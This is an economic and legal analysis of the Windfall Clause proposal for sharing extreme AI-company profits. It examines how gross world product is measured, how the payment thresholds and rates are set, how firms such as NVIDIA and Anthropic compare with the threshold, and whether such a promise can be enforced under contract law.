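| 2026 forecast, market rates | $126.3 trillion | $126 billion | $1.26 trillion | $12.6 trillion |
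| 2026 forecast, PPP | $222.8 trillion | $223 billion | $2.23 trillion | $22.3 trillion |

The October forecast moves the 2026 windfall threshold at market rates up to about $1.28 trillion. The choice of measure already matters for one real firm. Alphabet's net income for the first nine months of 2026, which ABC Color put at $200.9 billion, is well above 0.1% of GWP at market rates but below 0.1% at PPP. (Its income before tax, which is what the clause would count, is higher.)

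Market exchange rates fit the formula better than purchasing power parity (PPP) because a signatory's accountants also use market rates to convert foreign profit into dollars. Dividing the firm's profit by a PPP total would value its Indian earnings, for example, at one rate and the rest of India's economy at another. Using PPP consistently would require splitting the firm's profit by country and adjusting each part for local prices. Large firms can move profit between countries on paper, so the result would be easy to manipulate.

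The case for PPP is that it comes closer to measuring the quantity of goods and services and does not jump when exchange rates do. However, PPP figures are also revised. Statisticians collect the necessary prices only every few years, and the IMF lists eight publications between 1993 and 2024 that explain its PPP weights or changes to them.

Using PPP would not have to make the clause more generous to firms, because the drafters could set lower percentages. In 2025, a threshold of 0.56% of GWP at PPP would have equaled one of 1% at market rates. But the PPP total was 52% larger than the market total in 2018 and 78% larger in 2025, so percentages that gave equal thresholds when a firm signed would give different ones later.

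### The two measures in the 2020 report

O'Keefe and colleagues appear to use both market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) without saying so. They placed Saudi Aramco and Apple in brackets by dividing each company's 2018 profits by the World Bank's figure for gross world product, in current dollars at market rates. Their figure of $268 trillion for 2060 comes from a long-term forecast by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which normally states such forecasts in PPP terms.

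In 2018, Aramco's net income was 0.129% of GWP at market rates, making it the only firm O'Keefe and colleagues found in the second bracket. At PPP, the IMF's GWP total for that year was $132.7 trillion, which lowers Aramco's share to 0.084%, and no firm would have owed anything based on net income.

If the 2060 forecast is in PPP terms, the example based on it understates the payment. Nobody knows how far apart the two measures will be in 2060, but at the 2018 ratio, $268 trillion at PPP would be about $176 trillion at market rates. The imagined firm with a $5 trillion profit would then owe about $664 billion instead of $488 billion. The illustrative function itself is unaffected, but readers who used the example to judge whether the payments would be large enough probably relied on a figure that was too low.

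### How an error in GWP changes the payment

The effect of an error follows from the brackets. Let Π be the firm's profit and G be GWP, both in dollars. A firm whose profit is between 1% and 10% of GWP owes two amounts:

- 1% of its profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, which is 0.01 × 0.009G = 0.00009G;
- 20% of its profit above 1% of GWP, which is 0.2 × (Π − 0.01G) = 0.2Π − 0.002G.

Adding them gives

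Payment = 0.2Π − 0.00191G

Each extra $1 trillion of measured GWP lowers the payment by $1.91 billion. It raises the windfall threshold by $10 billion, so the firm owes 1% instead of 20% on $10 billion of profit and saves $1.9 billion. It also raises the 0.1% threshold by $1 billion, which saves the firm another $10 million.

The same steps give 0.01Π − 0.00001G in the second bracket and 0.5Π − 0.03191G in the top one. If GWP is $1 trillion higher, a firm with profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP owes $10 million less, while a firm with profits above 10% owes almost $32 billion less.

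Suppose a signatory had earned $2 trillion in 2025. The table shows what it would have owed under different estimates of that year's GWP.

| Estimate of 2025 GWP | GWP | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Market rates, April 2026 edition | $118.2 trillion | $174.3 billion |
| Market rates, October 2025 edition | $117.2 trillion | $176.2 billion |
| Market rates, if all other currencies were worth 10% less in dollars | about $109.4 trillion | about $191 billion |
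| PPP, April 2026 edition | $210.3 trillion | $17.9 billion |

The revision changes the payment by about 1%, or two billion dollars. That is enough to be worth suing over, but not enough to change whether the clause was worth having. Measuring gross world product at PPP cuts the payment by 90%, because it moves the firm below the windfall threshold.

Errors in estimating GWP have the largest relative effect on the payment of a firm that has only just crossed the threshold. If a firm's profit is exactly 1% of GWP, an estimate of GWP that is 1% too low raises its payment by about 21%. The same error raises the payment by 0.9% for a firm at 2% of GWP and by about 0.2% for a firm at 5%. Payments near the threshold are small, however. In 2025, the firm at 1% would have owed $10.6 billion, and the error would have added about $2.3 billion.

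### When the dollar rises or falls

The third row of the table shows how a stronger dollar would affect a firm that earned all its profit in dollars. About three-quarters of world output comes from outside the United States. If every other currency lost 10% of its dollar value, measured GWP would fall by about $8.8 trillion and the firm would owe about $17 billion more, even though no country was producing less.

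In 2022, gross world product rose by 11% at PPP but by only 4.3% at market rates, because the dollar had become much stronger. If the market-rate total had also risen by 11%, it would have been about $6.6 trillion higher, and a signatory above the windfall threshold would have owed about $12.7 billion less on the same profit.

The problem is worst for a firm whose earnings are concentrated in one currency, and a firm that sells all over the world is partly protected. If three-quarters of its $2 trillion profit came from other currencies, the 10% fall in those currencies would reduce its dollar profit and GWP by about the same percentage. Its profit as a share of GWP would stay about the same, and it would owe about $161 billion, about 8% less than before.

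Averaging exchange rates over three years would smooth out most of these swings. The IMF already averages market rates over the preceding three years when it weights countries for some regional figures. The clause would have to convert the firm's foreign profits at the same average rates, or it would lose the natural protection just described.

### When growth raises the threshold

Growth in GWP raises the thresholds as an error does, but this effect is intended. In April 2026, the IMF forecast that GWP at market rates would reach $131.9 trillion in 2027 and $158.4 trillion in 2031. The windfall threshold would rise from $1.18 trillion in 2025 to $1.58 trillion in 2031, partly because of inflation. A firm earning $1.3 trillion every year would be above the threshold in 2025 and 2026 but below it from 2027. Its payment would drop from about $34 billion for 2025 to less than $12 billion for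 2027.

Much faster growth would have a much larger effect. A firm with $2 trillion in profit owes $209 billion when GWP is $100 trillion. If GWP doubles to $200 trillion and the firm's profit stays the same, it owes $18 billion, which is 91% less.

This is reasonable if most people share in the growth. The firm controls half the share of the world economy that it did before, so there is less reason to worry about its power. Governments also have more money. If they collected a quarter of output in taxes, their revenue would rise by $25 trillion a year, far more than the lost $191 billion. A lower payment would also be fair if the doubling came only from inflation, because the firm's $2 trillion would buy half as much as before.

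It is not reasonable if the growth goes to the owners of AI. Suppose that wages fall from $55 trillion of the original $100 trillion to $50 trillion while output doubles. Workers now face the unemployment and low pay that the clause was supposed to relieve, but the signatory's payment has collapsed. Fifty firms of the same size would together earn $100 trillion and owe $900 billion, less than a fifth of the $5 trillion that workers had lost.

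Gross world product (GWP) measures total output, so it does not show who receives the gains from AI. Nayebi (2026) argues in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* that whether those gains become public benefits, private profits or lower prices also depends on taxes, public ownership and competition. Nayebi's model, which uses figures for the US economy, asks how productive AI must be to pay for a public transfer worth 11% of GDP. If the public receives about 15% of the income from AI capital, AI must be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks that machines can do. If the public receives 33%, AI must be about 3.2 times as productive. The model is a stress test that assumes no new kinds of work appear, so readers should not rely heavily on the exact multiples. But it gives a good reason not to treat a larger GWP as proof that governments can help the people who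 lost out.

Global growth has recently become more concentrated. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reported that the IMF expected growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, partly because of spending on AI infrastructure. Only 32 countries accounted for 95% of the growth, down from 54 in the April forecast. Under the illustrative function, growth in those 32 countries raises the threshold everywhere, so people in the other countries can expect less from a signatory even if their own incomes have not risen.

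A clause could guard against this by raising its thresholds only as fast as world output or total wages, whichever grew more slowly. In the example where wages fall, the firm would still owe at least $209 billion. But wage statistics are worse than output statistics, especially in countries where many people work for themselves, and outsiders would find the clause harder to check. Still, without such a rule, the payment could shrink in the situation that most worried O'Keefe and colleagues.

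### What GDP leaves out

GDP values most goods and services at the price buyers pay, so a free service adds little to it, however useful it is. If parents replace a paid tutor with a free AI system, spending on tutoring falls even if their children learn more. Total GDP may not fall, since the parents can spend the money on something else, but it does not count the better teaching.

GWP excludes free services, so it understates what people receive. This makes the windfall function's thresholds too low, and the firm pays more. The effect is modest. If AI provided free services worth $10 trillion a year, counting them would reduce the payment of a firm in the 20% bracket by $19.1 billion. Leaving them out is also more practical, because nobody can observe what a free service is worth and a signatory would benefit from a high estimate.

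The formula still gives a sensible answer when prices fall, because profit and GWP are measured in the same year's prices. Suppose AI cuts all prices in half and people buy twice as much. GWP in current dollars stays at $100 trillion, and a firm with a profit of $2 trillion still owes $209 billion. That payment now buys twice as much for its recipients, just as the profit the firm keeps buys twice as much for its shareholders.

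The windfall function would give the wrong result if someone divided profit in current prices by a gross world product figure adjusted for inflation. This is an easy mistake because people often find the adjusted series first. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, for example, gives world output at PPP and in 2021 prices. Both choices suit comparisons of living standards across centuries, but both would be wrong for the windfall function.

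### Who settles the figure

O'Keefe and colleagues recommend naming a specific, unbiased, expert body to determine GWP. They cite O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), a study of legal tools for making decisions now that bind people later. With such a body, a court would not have to choose between rival economists, and the signatory would have no part in producing the number.

The World Bank and the IMF are both well suited to estimating gross world product (GWP) for a windfall clause, because they already publish world totals for other purposes. Either would be less suitable if the clause also made it responsible for distributing the money, since a lower GWP estimate would then increase its own budget.

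Governments have more opportunity to influence the figure because they supply the national data. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI firm could exaggerate its GDP. But even if China overstated its output by 5%, measured GWP would rise by only about $1.1 trillion, and a signatory in the 20% bracket would save about $2.1 billion. That is a small sum for a firm earning over a trillion dollars, and falsifying national accounts would be a clumsy way to obtain it.

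Besides naming the body whose figures it uses, the clause should specify GDP in current dollars at market exchange rates, the publication and the edition. It could, for instance, base the payment on the IMF's April estimate and allow one correction a year later, with no further changes. If the IMF changed its method, the clause could require comparing the old and new totals for the same year and adjusting the thresholds to match. If the new method raised measured GWP by 5%, the windfall threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.95%, keeping the dollar amount the same.

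The clause also needs a second publisher in case the first stops publishing, and an independent expert who can choose a replacement if both stop. The expert should decide nothing else. An expert who could also define "gross world product" could switch from market exchange rates to PPP, which would cut the payment from the firm that earned $2 trillion in 2025 from $174 billion to $18 billion.

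## Choosing the thresholds and rates

After deciding how to measure profit and gross world product (GWP), the drafters of a clause still have to choose its thresholds and rates. The illustrative function has three thresholds, at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of GWP, and four marginal rates, of 0%, 1%, 20% and 50%. O’Keefe and colleagues chose round numbers, without deriving them from a model of the economy, and compared them with real firms' profits and with what companies already give away and pay in tax. Several of these comparisons are less close than they appear, and AI profits have grown a great deal since 2020.

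### Where the thresholds come from

Each threshold is ten times the one below it. The lowest, 0.1% of GWP, was about $86 billion in 2018, more than almost any company earned. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only Saudi Aramco above it. By their figures, Aramco would have owed a small amount, although they also write that no existing firm would owe anything. A threshold at this level exempts ordinary companies but still starts the payments well before a windfall.

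The 1% threshold is based on history, since O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm whose profits had ever reached 1% of GWP. Aramco's pre-tax profit in 2018 was about 0.25% of GWP. But history sets only a lower limit on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5% would also have been higher than any profit they found, and their argument favors 1% over 0.5% only because 1% is a rounder number and makes the promise cheaper for firms.

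The wide gap between 0.1% and 1% gives a signatory time to practice. O'Keefe and colleagues think it unlikely that a firm's profits would jump quickly from the first bracket to the third. If a firm's share of GWP doubled every year, it would take a little over three years to rise from 0.1% to 1%. With 20% annual growth, it would take more than twelve years.

NVIDIA, which designs chips for training and running AI systems, reported income before tax of $141.5 billion for the year to January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). This was 0.12% of 2025 GWP, up from 0.075% the year before. Under the illustrative function, NVIDIA would have owed about $233 million for that year.

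### Would 10% of GWP mean half the world's revenue?

O'Keefe and colleagues find it difficult to imagine any firm earning more than 10% of GWP. Even with an unusually high profit margin of 20%, they reason, such a firm would need sales equal to 50% of GWP, so at least half of the world's revenue would go to one company. They add that a marginal rate of 50% would then be acceptable, because there would be little room for competitors.

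The sales figure is right, but the world's total revenue is much larger than GWP. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread to a customer for $3. Total sales are $6, but GDP is $3 because it counts the bread and not the wheat and flour used to make it. World revenue exceeds GWP for the same reason. If world revenue were twice GWP, a firm with revenue equal to 50% of GWP would have a quarter of the world's revenue.

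A 20% margin is also low compared with that of the most profitable AI company, NVIDIA, whose pre-tax profit was 66% of its sales in the year to January 2026. At a 66% margin, a firm could earn 10% of GWP on sales of about 15% of GWP, which would be less than 8% of world revenue on the same assumption.

Profit is part of the value a firm adds to the economy, so a firm that earned 10% of GWP from its own business would be producing at least a tenth of world output. In 2026 its profit would be about $12.6 trillion, more than half of China's output. O'Keefe and colleagues are therefore right that the top bracket is very remote.

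The paper's defense of the 50% rate is weaker. A firm with 8% of the world's revenue might still have serious rivals, and giving up half of each extra dollar of profit could hurt it against a rival that had not signed. A better argument for the rate is that a firm with profits of 10% of GWP would already be keeping more than 8% of GWP after the payment, or over $10 trillion a year in today's economy, and could very likely afford to compete.

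### Why 1% and 20%

The 1% rate is based on corporate philanthropy. A Chronicle of Philanthropy survey, cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, found that a typical Fortune 500 company, one of the 500 largest American firms by revenue, gives away about 1% of its pre-tax earnings. A signatory in the second bracket would owe less than 1% of its total profit, because the rate applies only to profit above 0.1% of GWP. For example, a signatory with profits equal to 0.2% of GWP would owe 0.5% of its total profit.

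Other precedents would support a higher figure. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American companies formed an informal "5 percent club" whose members gave 5% of pre-tax earnings to charity. Google, however, announced in 2004 that it would contribute roughly 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation. A large company might give 1% anyway, so that rate is easy to accept, but by itself it would raise little new money.

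The 20% rate is based on corporate tax rates. It is slightly below both the US federal rate of 21% and the worldwide average, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe the clause at this level as a second layer of taxation. The clause would take a smaller share of a firm's total profit than a 20% corporate tax, because a corporate tax usually applies to all profit and the clause applies only to profit above the windfall threshold.

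Tax rates are an imperfect guide for another reason. Companies can tolerate a 21% tax partly because their domestic competitors pay it too, whereas only signatories would pay the 20%, on top of their taxes. The comparison also depends on the date, since the US rate was 35% until 2018 and the same reasoning before then would have led to a much higher number.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies tend to invest less when corporate taxes rise, although economists disagree about how much less. They expect the clause to have a similar effect. In the 2019 paper, they suggest that the clause could release a firm from its obligations if tax and clause payments together exceeded some reasonable level. This limit would protect investment, but it would let a government reduce the clause payment by raising its own taxes.

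### Kinks and notches

Economists call a jump in the marginal rate a *kink* and a jump in the total amount owed a *notch*. The illustrative function has kinks at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of GWP but no notches, which is one of its main strengths.

Suppose GWP is $100 trillion and a signatory is earning exactly $1 trillion, so it owes $9 billion. It is considering a new product that would add $50 billion to its profit. Under the illustrative function, it would owe 20% of the extra profit, or $10 billion, and keep $40 billion, so it should launch the product.

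Suppose that crossing the threshold made the 20% rate apply to the whole profit. Launching a successful product would raise what the firm owes from $9 billion to $210 billion and leave it $151 billion poorer, so it would do better to delay the launch or find $50 billion of extra expenses.

A notch would also make payments very sensitive to small statistical errors. When the IMF revised its estimate of GWP for 2025 from $117.17 trillion to $118.18 trillion, a firm with a profit of $1.175 trillion would have gone from just above the 1% threshold to just below it. With a notch, the revision would have cut its payment from $235 billion to about $10.6 billion. With a kink, the payment would have fallen from $11.2 billion to $10.6 billion, so the firm would have had much less to gain from a lawsuit over which estimate to use.

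Studies of individual taxpayers support the distinction. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Emmanuel Saez (2010) found little clustering of American taxpayers' incomes at most points where marginal rates change, although self-employed people clustered clearly at the first such point in a tax credit for low earners. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied Pakistan's income tax, which at the time charged a higher rate on a person's entire income once it passed a threshold. Incomes piled up just below the thresholds and were scarce just above them. Even so, many people stayed in the range where earning less would have left them better off, perhaps because they had not noticed or could not easily change their income.

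A firm earning a trillion dollars would notice the higher marginal rate above 1% of GWP, and it would have expert accountants and more ways to adjust its reported income than a salaried worker has. It probably resembles the self-employed taxpayers in Saez's study more than the employees, so drafters should expect some bunching at that threshold even without a notch. Moving $100 billion of profit from a year above the threshold to a year below it would save a signatory $19 billion.

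The total obligation rises without jumps. O'Keefe and colleagues call this rise smooth, but strictly it is only continuous, because the rate on each extra dollar of profit changes abruptly at two points. At the windfall threshold of 1% of GWP, the rate becomes twenty times as high, and the amount a firm keeps of each extra dollar falls from 99 to 80 cents. At 10% of GWP, that amount falls from 80 to 50 cents, so the second change may matter more to the firm.

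Drafters could soften a kink while keeping brackets, but the loss of revenue seems large for the benefit. If the rate were 10% between 1% and 2% of GWP, and 20% only above that, the amount a firm keeps from each extra dollar of profit would fall in two steps of about ten cents. The beneficiaries would lose 0.1% of GWP a year from every signatory with profits above 2% of GWP. In a $100 trillion economy, that is $100 billion, nearly half of what a firm at 2% would otherwise owe.

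### What $488 billion would pay for

O'Keefe and colleagues also want the payment to be large enough to address the problems that motivate the clause. They test this with the hypothetical firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion, and owes $488.12 billion.

The payment is 9.8% of the firm's profit and 0.18% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it is more than the $427.7 billion Americans gave to charity in 2018 and about 10% of the US federal budget for 2019.

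These comparisons make the payment look bigger than it is, because they set a sum from 2060 against spending four decades earlier. Public budgets would presumably grow with the economy. The same 0.18% share of GWP in 2026 would be about $230 billion, closer to a twentieth of that budget. (Inflation works slightly in the other direction, since the $488 billion is in 2010 dollars.)

If ten billion people were alive in 2060, dividing the money equally would give each of them about $49 a year. The same sum could instead provide $5,000 a year to about 98 million people, roughly 1% of the world's population. That would help a great deal after a regional collapse in employment, but very little if most of the world's workers had lost their jobs. The public transfer in Nayebi's model is 11% of GDP, about sixty times as large a share of output.

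Raising the rate would not close that gap, because the size of the firm's profit is the main limit on the payment. Doubling the rate from 20% to 40% would increase the payment to $952 billion, or about $95 per person. Even if the firm gave away its entire profit, which would leave it no reason to earn more, the total would be less than 2% of GWP. For one signatory to owe 11% of GWP under the illustrative function, it would have to earn about 28% of GWP.

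Two of the example's assumptions also fit together badly. O'Keefe and colleagues chose 2060 because 2061 was the median date by which surveyed AI researchers expected AI to outperform people at all economically relevant tasks. But the GWP figure comes from an ordinary long-term forecast, which they warn may not account for such AI. If AI doubled GWP to $536 trillion and the firm still earned $5 trillion, its profit would be 0.93% of GWP, below the windfall threshold. The firm would then owe $44.6 billion, less than $5 per person.

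The payment in the example would create a substantial humanitarian fund, but it would not replace lost wages across the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that others would also have to act. They require the money to mitigate the problems significantly, and $488 billion a year could do that if the distributors chose recipients carefully.

### Will any firm reach the threshold?

Some critics doubt that a firm will ever earn enough to owe a serious amount. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues also called the necessary profits difficult to imagine. They answer that the clause would not have failed if no firm owed much, since it is meant only for an extreme outcome and other policies should deal with milder ones. They also hope a better function would make large obligations "neither too likely nor too unlikely".

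Profits large enough to reach the threshold are easier to imagine now. In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, which describes a proposed global fund for such profits, said the most profitable company was several hundred billion dollars short of the threshold. NVIDIA is still further away than "several hundred billion" suggests, but its profits are growing fast. Its income before tax was $141.4 billion in the six months to July 2026, almost exactly what it had earned in the whole previous financial year (NVIDIA, 2026). About $24 billion of the six-month figure came from gains on shares in other companies.

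Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reported that in the next quarter, revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier and net income was $65.3 billion. At the tax rate of about 17% Nvidia expected for the year, this implies a pre-tax profit of about $79 billion. Four such quarters would yield a pre-tax profit of about $315 billion, or about 25% of the 2026 windfall threshold of roughly $1.26 trillion.

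On the IMF's April forecast, the threshold will keep rising, to $1.58 trillion in 2031. To reach that, NVIDIA would have to increase its profit fivefold in five years, or by about 38% a year. This is far slower than its current growth, and the company is preparing to expand. It has committed to take $203 billion of supplies and capacity in its 2028 financial year, more than three times its cost of sales in the year to January 2026.

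However, for NVIDIA to earn $1.58 trillion a year at its recent margin, its customers would have to spend about $2.4 trillion a year. That is twelve times the total capital investment planned for 2026 by Alphabet, one of the biggest spenders on AI. In two consecutive quarters, Alphabet's investment already exceeded the cash its business produced. NVIDIA's customers could keep spending at that rate only if they earned much more from AI.

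The companies that develop AI models are much further from the threshold. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Both figures are for the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Most of the loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge, recorded because the company's rising valuation raised the cost of its convertible notes and similar obligations. The operating loss was only $693 million.

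Even if Anthropic could keep half its revenue as profit, it would need about $2.5 trillion of sales a year to reach the windfall threshold. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up fourteenfold from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and the threshold would require nearly eighty times that annual rate. Two more years of the same growth would take it past $2.5 trillion, but growth at that rate would soon require more revenue than the world economy could supply, so past growth is a poor basis for predicting either that Anthropic will reach the threshold or that it won't.

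This evidence suggests that a company similar to some that already exist could now reach the windfall threshold. A single firm still looks unlikely to do so within five years, since that would take several more years of exceptional growth.

A more difficult version of the objection is that the money could arrive too late. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers, while others build AI or work alongside it. As AI improves, the wages of the workers it can replace fall. If one company controls AI, its profit at first grows more slowly than the sum needed to restore those workers to their earlier standard of living. A tax on that profit could not cover the sum alone, so the government would also have to tax the workers who gain from AI. The profit would be enough only after AI had become much more productive.

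The model does not cover mass unemployment, because replaced workers move to other tasks at lower pay. But its result would probably apply to any profit-based clause. A lower threshold would bring in some money earlier, though profits in the first years might be too small to cover workers' losses, whatever the threshold.

### When several firms share the profits

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one or a few firms could dominate the AI industry, but their function works much better for one firm than for a few.

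Suppose AI companies' profits total 9% of GWP. If one signatory earns all of that profit, it owes 0.009% of GWP on the second bracket and 20% of the next 8%, or 1.609% in total. If nine signatories each earn 1%, none has any profit in the third bracket, so each owes 0.009% and together they owe 0.081%. In a $100 trillion economy, the yearly payment is $1.609 trillion in the first case and $81 billion in the second, although the industry's profit is the same.

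This happens because every firm gets its own set of lower brackets. For N signatories that each earn at least 1% of GWP and together earn 9%,

Total owed = 1.8 − 0.191 × N, as a percentage of GWP

so each additional firm reduces the payment by 0.191% of GWP, or $191 billion in this example. The same arithmetic makes spin-offs attractive, but here nobody has tried to avoid anything. The industry simply has nine successful companies.

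If the main worry is concentrated power, it is reasonable for nine firms to pay less than one would. With nine, no single board controls a tenth of the world economy, the firms can check each other's political influence, and customers can change suppliers. But the clause is also meant to help people who lose their jobs, and they need as much help when nine firms have replaced them as when one has. Shareholders may not be much more diverse either, since many of the same investors would own shares in all nine.

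Another reply is that competition would reduce prices, so nine firms would not together earn 9% of GWP for long. That may be true, and consumers would then receive some of the gains directly, but it does not address the example, in which the firms do earn that much.

The most direct remedy is to lower the windfall threshold. The table shows the total owed, as a percentage of GWP, for different starting levels of the 20% rate, with the rest of the function unchanged. The last row shows the total owed when the original function is applied once to the combined profits of all signatories.

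| Rule | One firm at 9% | Three firms at 3% | Nine firms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% rate begins at 1% of GWP | 1.609 | 1.227 | 0.081 |
| 20% rate begins at 0.5% | 1.704 | 1.512 | 0.936 |
| 20% rate begins at 0.25% | 1.752 | 1.655 | 1.364 |
| Industry-wide threshold of 1% | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 |

Halving the threshold to 0.5% of GWP would raise more than eleven times as much from the nine firms, but only 6% more from a single firm at 9%. This is a strong argument for a lower threshold, particularly since 0.5% would still exceed any historical profit that O'Keefe and colleagues found.

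The disadvantage is that firms would be much more likely to owe something. In 2026, a threshold of 0.5% would be about $631 billion. If NVIDIA sustained its latest quarterly profit for a year, it would earn about half of that, which is almost enough to reach a threshold of 0.25%, or about $316 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the low probability of a large payment to persuade directors to sign and to show that signing is lawful. A threshold of 0.25% would undermine that reasoning for the most successful firms, while 0.5% would probably leave most of it intact.

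An industry-wide threshold would remove the problem without lowering the level of profit at which payments begin. The clause would add up all signatories' profits, apply the function to the total, and divide the payment among the firms in proportion to their profits. Each of the nine firms would owe about 0.179% of GWP, or 18% of its profit. It would still keep about 82 cents of each extra dollar it earned, so it would have a good reason to earn more.

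But each firm's payment would then depend on who else had signed. A lone signatory with profits of 1% of GWP would owe 0.009% of GWP. If a second firm of the same size joined, the two would owe 0.209% together, and the first firm's payment would be more than eleven times as large as before. Early signatories would therefore have a financial reason to discourage others from joining. A start-up with a small profit would also owe 18% of it if the other signatories together earned 9% of GWP. Exempting each firm's first 0.1% of GWP in profit would protect the start-up at little cost.

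The companies would also have to share financial information and write joint rules. O'Keefe and colleagues note that cooperation between competitors can attract antitrust scrutiny, although the US Federal Trade Commission has recognized that joint projects for social benefit need not harm competition. An independent administrator could collect the figures so that rivals would not have to exchange them.

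As a compromise, the clause could keep individual thresholds but lower them as signatories' combined profits rose. The reduction would have to be gradual, because a sudden one would create a notch, where one more dollar of profit causes a jump in payments. Suppose the 20% rate began at 0.25% of GWP instead of 1% whenever combined profits passed 5% of GWP. If ten firms each earned 0.5% of GWP in a $100 trillion economy, one more dollar of profit at any of them would raise every firm's payment from $4 billion to $51.5 billion.

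No threshold would help if competition eliminated the profits. In Jackson and Kanik's model, when many firms compete to supply AI, they have no monopoly profits to share. AI also spreads faster and replaces more workers than it would under a monopoly. The gains go to consumers and to workers whose skills complement AI. A government could tax those gains, but a promise by AI firms to share their profits would raise almost nothing.

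## Setting small payments below the windfall threshold

The illustrative function's 1% rate on profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product (GWP) would raise little money, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it may deter some firms from signing. They include it because early payments would be evidence that the firm meant its promise to be legally binding, and would give everyone practice in measuring profit and paying the right amount. The payments would also give the recipient, the body that distributes the money, a reason to exist while the sums are still too small to cause disputes.

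Payments from any signatory would give the recipient practice, but one firm's payments are not evidence of another firm's intentions. This is a weakness of the 1% bracket, because some leading AI developers lose money and would pay nothing.

### Payments as evidence

Decades could pass between signing and a windfall. New managers facing a bill for tens of billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to argue that their predecessors had signed a statement of good intentions rather than a contract. That would be harder to argue if the firm had already been making small payments for years.

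Lawyers call such conduct partial performance. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on *R.G. Group, Inc. v. the Horn & Hardart Company* (1984), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied New York law. The Second Circuit (2009) listed partial performance among four factors that help show whether the parties meant an oral agreement to bind them, though no single factor is decisive. *Preliminary Negotiations or Binding Obligations*, a law review article, lists the other three as the language the parties used, the terms they left open, and whether people usually put that type of contract in writing.

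Courts developed these factors largely for oral or unfinished agreements, whereas a windfall clause would be a signed document. A sentence in the clause stating that both sides intend it to be legally binding would probably be stronger evidence of that intent than ten years of small payments, and it would cost nothing. Payments would still help if the wording were unclear. In a dispute over a signed agreement, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit noted that the parties' performance after signing could clarify whether they had meant it to bind them.

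Early payments may be more useful as evidence of what the terms mean. After eight years of calculating its payment from consolidated pre-tax profit and GWP at market exchange rates, a signatory can hardly claim in the ninth that the clause covers only AI profit.

### When a promise to give becomes enforceable

Intent alone does not make the clause enforceable, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift unless the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The simplest solution is for the recipient to promise something, such as publicizing the firm's giving or setting up charitable programs. The clause is then an ordinary contract, even though the two promises differ enormously in value.

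If the recipient promises nothing, O'Keefe and colleagues turn to the doctrine of promissory estoppel. A court can enforce a promise if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, they did rely on it, and only enforcement would avoid an injustice. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a pledge to a charity as binding even without proof that anyone relied on it.

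One of the *Restatement*'s examples resembles a windfall clause with early payments. A donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly installments, pays two, and dies. In that example, the promise binds the donor's estate because the university decided to continue its fundraising campaign, not because the donor had paid two installments.

California and New York still require some actual reliance on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a body to receive the windfall would be enough, as would persuading other firms to sign. Having a recipient therefore helps legally as well as practically, because the recipient can show that it hired staff and made plans because of the promise. It would also help the recipient's case if a shareholder asked a Delaware court to stop a payment, since the court would weigh the harm to innocent parties. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the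 court to protect a recipient with a contractual right to the money.

Even if a court enforces the promise, it may not award the full amount. Under promissory estoppel, it may award only what the recipient lost by relying on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this unlikely and cite a 1902 California case in which the court enforced a promise of $2,000 in full although the other side had spent only $1,505. But that promise was only about a third larger than the spending. If a recipient had spent $50 million preparing for a payment of $200 billion, the promise would be 4,000 times as large as the spending, and a judge might well hesitate to enforce it in full. Drafters would be safer with a real exchange of promises.

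Regular payments should not give shareholders repeated chances to challenge the clause. In Delaware, shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue. A court there ruled in 1993 that carrying out a ten-year shipping contract did not restart the three-year period, because each payment was a legal obligation and not a new wrong.

### Doubts about remedies

A binding promise is worth little if no court will order an adequate remedy when the firm breaks it. This became a central worry in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The introductory post, *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, proposed to examine the clause under several important legal systems and offer guidance to lawyers outside the United States. The author shelved the project in 2023.

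In England, for example, promissory estoppel does not by itself give anyone a right to sue. A firm can make a gift enforceable by promising it in a deed, a document with special formalities. But if the recipient gave nothing in return, a court will not order specific performance, which would require the firm to do exactly what it promised. Even if the recipient did give something in return, the court may decide that money is an adequate remedy, and it will not force a firm to break a contract with an innocent third party.

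Greenman, commenting on the series, agreed that a recipient could easily prove damages if a firm reported windfall profits and then failed to pay. Damages are harder to prove if the firm breaches before the windfall. In Greenman's example, a sophisticated shareholder believes that one of the firm's business units has a 30% chance of soon developing a product that would trigger the clause, but few others know of or share this belief.

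Suppose the firm breaks the clause by selling that unit. The recipient would have to persuade a judge that the lost windfall was more than remote speculation, using technical evidence that the firm controls. If the firm expected to owe $200 billion and thought the recipient had a 30% chance of recovering the full amount, breaking the clause would cost it $60 billion on average, plus legal fees. The firm would save about $140 billion through what lawyers and economists call efficient breach.

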